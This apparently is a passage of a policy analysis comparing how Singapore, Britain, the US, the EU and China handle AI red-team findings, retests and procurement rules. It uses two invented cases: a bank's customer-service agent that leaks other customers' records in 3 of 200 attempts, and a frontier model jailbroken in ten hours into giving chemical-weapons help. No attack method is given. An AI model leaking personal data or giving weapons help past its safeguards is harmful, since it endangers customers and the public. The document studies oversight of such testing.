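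The European Commission can also fine developers and restrict their models. MPs on Britain's business committee and Anthropic's Dario Amodei want governments to be able to block dangerous models. The British business secretary fears that the country would lose access to models if it passed a testing law. Blocking a release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

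Companies are less willing to look for flaws when the consequences of finding them are severe. Some clients of Britain's CHECK scheme suspected other organisations of this. A developer that could lose a launch over one bad result has an even stronger reason to keep its tests narrow. A company should have less say over who tests it and what they test as the potential harm to it from a finding increases.

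### An agent that leaks customers' data

In an invented example, a bank hires a red team before launching its customer-service agent. The team uses dummy accounts to make 200 attempts to extract other customers' records. Three succeed, a leak rate of 1.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.3 to 4.3 per cent. At a rate of 1.5 per cent, somebody who made 100 similar, independent attempts would have about a 78 per cent chance of getting at least one record.

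In Singapore, the testers report a finding to the bank, and AI TAP's published terms don't require them to tell anyone else. The AI Verify Foundation lets the bank decide whether to accept the risk. There is no deadline for a repair and no compulsory retest. IMDA's voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) suggests that companies may repeat tests after a repair to check that the application meets their thresholds.

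If the bank bought the agent from a supplier, the supplier should tell the bank about tests. In its guidelines, Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) expects suppliers that process data for a client to share testing metrics, and gives the client primary responsibility for complying with data protection law. DSCI's *Brief on Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data* (2026) notes that the June draft mentioned metrics from data-leakage tests. The final guidelines are advisory, but Rajah & Tann Asia's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* (2026) predicts that they will play a key role in deciding whether an organisation broke the law. If a bank launched the agent without fixing the leak, its own red-team report could later be used against it.

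If the agent leaks real customers' data, the bank has 30 days to assess whether it must report the breach and, if it must, three calendar days from that decision to do so, according to PDPC's *Guide on Managing and Notifying Data Breaches under the PDPA* (2021). The bank must report any breach that affects 500 or more people. It must report a leak of three customers' records only if the leak is likely to cause significant harm, which depends on what the agent revealed. The regulations in Singapore Statutes Online's *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* (2012) treat a leak of an account number together with the password or code that gives access to the account as meeting this test. The bank can also report a smaller breach voluntarily, which the PDPC may treat as a mitigating factor.

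British and EU data protection law similarly doesn't apply to a leak of dummy records. If the records were real, the bank would normally have 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Neither Britain nor the EU generally requires companies to report a failed test of this kind or to commission a retest, though both require them to protect personal data properly. The agent probably isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, so no notified body would see the result.

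Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that ministers plan to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Ministers have not yet settled the definition that would determine whether the bank's three leaks count as a near miss.

In the United States, no general federal law requires the bank to report the test. After a real leak, the bank would have to follow state breach laws, whose deadlines vary. Federal bank regulators also expect prompt notice of unauthorised access to sensitive customer information.

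In China, the bank might have to complete a security filing if its agent served the public. An agent that gave acceptable answers 98.5 per cent of the time would clear the 90 per cent pass mark for test questions, so the leak alone might not stop the launch. After a real leak, China's personal information law would require the bank to remedy it immediately and notify the authorities.

### A frontier model that gives weapons advice

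In another invented example, testers spend ten hours on an unreleased frontier model, get past its safeguards and obtain detailed help with a chemical weapon.

If Britain's AISI found the flaw, it would tell the developer, but it could not order a repair, require a retest or stop the launch. If a private team hired by the developer found the flaw, AISI might never hear about it. Singapore's AI Safety Institute could also test the model, but no law there requires a developer to submit a frontier model or fix what testers find. That may change, since CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported in October that the government was considering tougher rules for some uses.

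In the United States, CAISI would learn of the flaw if it had tested the model under a voluntary agreement. The hacking tests under the June order would not cover chemical weapons. No published federal rule sets a deadline for the developer to act, but the Commerce Department could try to restrict the model through export controls, as it did with Fable 5. Fable 5 became available again after CAISI tested new safeguards, so a retest can matter a great deal even where no rule requires one. California would require a large developer to summarise its risk assessments at launch, but the summary need not include the ten-hour result.

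The finding is more certain to be reported under the European Code of Practice, because a developer that has signed the Code must include it in its report to the AI Office before launch. The developer must also hold the model back if the risk exceeds the limits it has set for itself. The Code sets no deadline for repairs before launch, but the developer would need new evidence that its repair worked, which in practice means a retest. If the model were already on sale and the finding seriously undermined the developer's case that the risks were acceptable, the developer would have to update its report within a reasonable time.

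In China, the developer would have to complete its filing before offering the model to the public. A jailbreak that took ten hours to find might not affect the model's score on the filing's forbidden questions, though officials could still object if they learned of it. Once the service is public, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop it, retrain the model or take similar steps, and report to the authorities.

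| Object tested | Who picks the tester | Who sees the result | Consequence | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's agent, Singapore | The bank | The bank and the tester | The bank decides; it may have to report a real leak | No fixed date; later changes not covered |
| Bank's agent, UK | The bank | The bank and the tester | The bank decides; it may have to report a real leak | No fixed date |
| Bank's agent, US | The bank | The bank and the tester | The bank decides; state laws and bank regulators' rules apply to a real leak | No fixed date |
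| Bank's agent, EU | The bank | The bank and the tester | The bank decides; it may have to report a real leak | No fixed date |
| Bank's agent, China | The bank | The bank and the tester; officials if the agent needs a filing | The leak might not fail the filing's pass marks; the bank must remedy and report a real leak | New assessment after an important model update |
| Frontier model, Singapore | The developer | The developer and the tester | The developer decides | No fixed date |
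| Frontier model, UK | The developer, which may invite AISI | The developer and the tester | The developer decides; AISI can't block the launch | No fixed date |
| Frontier model, US | The developer, which may invite CAISI | The developer and the tester | The developer decides unless the government uses other powers, such as export controls | No fixed date |
| Frontier model, EU | The developer | The developer, the tester and the AI Office | The developer applies its own risk limits; the Commission can investigate, restrict or fine | Report updated after material changes, and normally every six months for the most capable models |
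| Frontier model, China | The provider, which may test the model itself | The provider, any outside assessor, and officials through the filing | Officials can hold up the filing | New assessment after an important model update |

### What governments ask for when they buy AI

When governments buy AI, they can set conditions that they haven't imposed by law. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo, M-26-04, on buying large language models. In a letter applying the memo to its own purchases, the Department of Energy (2026) explains that agencies must hold suppliers to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. An agency may also require the supplier to disclose its use of red teaming and its model evaluations, depending on how the agency plans to use the model, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government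 Contractors* (2025).

This is a weak requirement for adversarial testing. The agency can choose not to ask, and because the memo is mainly about bias, a supplier could disclose a red-teaming exercise that never looked for data leaks. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that suppliers may evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. However, agencies must change existing contracts where practicable, and before using any option to extend them (McCarter & English, 2026). Under the memo, agencies must also identify relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment" (quoted in GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*), so a supplier that breaks them risks losing money.

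The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has drafted a tougher contract clause. It was still a proposal in April 2026, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would let officials run their own automated benchmarks on the deployed system at any time, keep the test questions secret, and suspend the system's use until the supplier fixed any problems. It would also require suppliers to report confirmed or suspected security incidents within 72 hours.

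The clause doesn't mention red teaming, but it would let a government customer itself find a leak like the bank's and act on it without waiting for a regulator.

Another term in the draft could reduce safety. It bars an AI system from refusing government requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". A developer's safeguards against weapons misuse could count as such policies, since no general law defines what a model must refuse. A government could then buy a model whose safeguards had withstood months of adversarial testing and ask the supplier to lift some of them.

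*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, the British government's guidance for its own departments, covers AI they buy as well as AI they build. It recommends penetration tests of the interfaces that other software uses to reach a model, as well as checks for data leaks. It suggests that high-risk systems may need external audits before deployment. Senior officials then decide whether to launch. Departments can adapt this framework, so a British supplier can't assume that they will all ask for the same tests.

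### Pass marks or case-by-case judgement

Pass marks are predictable, but the bank's leak shows that the result can depend on how they are worded. If the limit were 2 per cent, the agent would pass on its measured rate of 1.5 per cent, but fail if the whole interval around that rate had to be below the limit. With only 200 attempts, it would have to leak nothing to pass the stricter version.

IMDA's kit rejects a universal pass mark and has each organisation set its own threshold before testing. That works well for a bank's commercial risks, but the bank doesn't bear all the harm when its agent reveals a customer's address. A regulator could reasonably set a minimum standard for personal data and let the bank set its other thresholds. The regulator could not take that minimum from a public benchmark because, as the kit points out, leaks depend on what data each application can reach.

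The kit also shows how easily a technical standard can go wrong. According to a footnote, detecting a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts. If detecting it means seeing at least one failure, 10,000 independent prompts give only about a 63 per cent chance, and reaching 99.99 per cent would take about 92,000. A pass mark based on the smaller number would let through many systems that should fail.

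Simple scores can also hide serious failures. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the foundation's testing tool converts a final score into a grade from A to E. An agent that leaked one address could get the same grade as an agent that leaked one password. The bank should therefore set separate limits for different kinds of data, and for some kinds a single leak should be enough to delay the launch.

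A pass mark is much harder to set for the weapons finding, because ten hours would have looked good next to the two models in AISI's earlier comparison but poor next to Fable 5.

Case-by-case judgement suits frontier models better, but the American recall showed that it needs rules too. A law could set a threshold that triggers a review without deciding its outcome. For example, if a team with a specified level of skill broke the safeguards in less than a set time, the developer might have to pause the launch, and officials might have two weeks to decide whether it could go ahead. The developer would know when to expect a decision, and officials could still consider how much the model's advice would help an attacker.

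### What should trigger a retest

Under the British guidance, departments should retest a model whenever it changes, such as when there is new data, a new model release or a change to the pipeline. This is the safest rule, but it is expensive if every retest needs human experts. Under China's standard, a new assessment is needed only after an "important" update, and the company decides what is important. The European Code is more specific, and its examples of changes that may require an updated report include further training, new tools and near misses.

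How the bank should retest after a change depends on what the change lets the agent do. Software can rerun all the old attacks after every change, however small. A human red team should return when the bank switches to a new model, connects a new source of data or gives the agent a new power, such as refunding larger sums. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) notes that Singapore's newer kit checks whether agents respect their permissions. A result obtained under the old permissions is weak evidence of how the agent will behave under new ones.

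The bank can't retest after a change it doesn't know about. Under GSA's draft, a supplier would have to make reasonable efforts to give the government 30 days with a major new version of a model, and 15 with a minor one, before withdrawing the old one. Thirty days would be long enough for a proper retest. But if a change weakened the model's safeguards, the supplier would have seven days after identifying the problem to report it. A bank with a similar contract could run a weakened agent for a week after the supplier identified the problem, so it should ask for notice before any planned change.

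A retest also has to be large enough. Suppose the bank adds a filter that has no effect, so the agent still leaks in 1.5 per cent of attempts. A retest of 50 independent attempts would find no leaks about 47 per cent of the time. With 200 attempts, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. IMDA's kit recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic. That may be enough for a first test, but it is far too few to confirm this repair. The testers should also vary the three attacks that worked, since those are the most likely to work again.

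Systems should also be retested at set intervals, even if nothing else prompts it, since attackers keep improving. A year would be a reasonable maximum interval for the bank's agent, with an earlier retest if somebody published an attack that worked on similar products. A frontier developer should probably retest more often, since more people are trying to break its model.

### Accepting another country's results

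Few countries could test every important model themselves, and making a developer repeat the same test in thirty countries would waste scarce experts' time. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports Teo's view that no country can tackle AI safety alone and that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's. Aviation authorities rely on one another's approvals, but they have had decades to agree on what an approval requires.

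AI testers have no agreement to accept each other's results, and the Singaporean and Korean institutes could have reached opposite verdicts on one of the agents they tested. The joint exercises help institutes compare methods but don't oblige them to accept each other's verdicts. The AI Act allows the EU to authorise assessment bodies from countries with which it has a suitable agreement, but only for high-risk systems, so this would not help a Singaporean firm sell a red-team report on a chatbot.

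American procurement rules treat compliance with foreign requirements more as something to declare than as evidence of quality. Under M-26-04, agencies may ask whether a supplier changed a model to comply with another government's regulations. GSA's draft would make suppliers disclose this and would ban foreign AI systems from the work. A European certificate could therefore lead an American buyer to ask more questions.

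Countries could start by accepting each other's test evidence while still making their own decisions. A German bank could use a Singaporean report that recorded three leaks in 200 attempts, check the logs, rerun a sample in German and apply its own limit. This would save most of the work. Countries would also avoid adopting each other's values, which matters with Chinese tests that measure political acceptability alongside discrimination and privacy.

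The weapons finding is harder to share because the evidence itself is dangerous. Two national institutes with security clearance could exchange the jailbreak and reproduce it, and AISI and CAISI have already tested some of the same Anthropic models. But a government that relied entirely on a foreign institute would learn only what that institute chose to share. During AISI's seventeen days without early access, Britain could have accepted every American test result but had no way to check the models itself. Muncaster reports that AISI has since resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.
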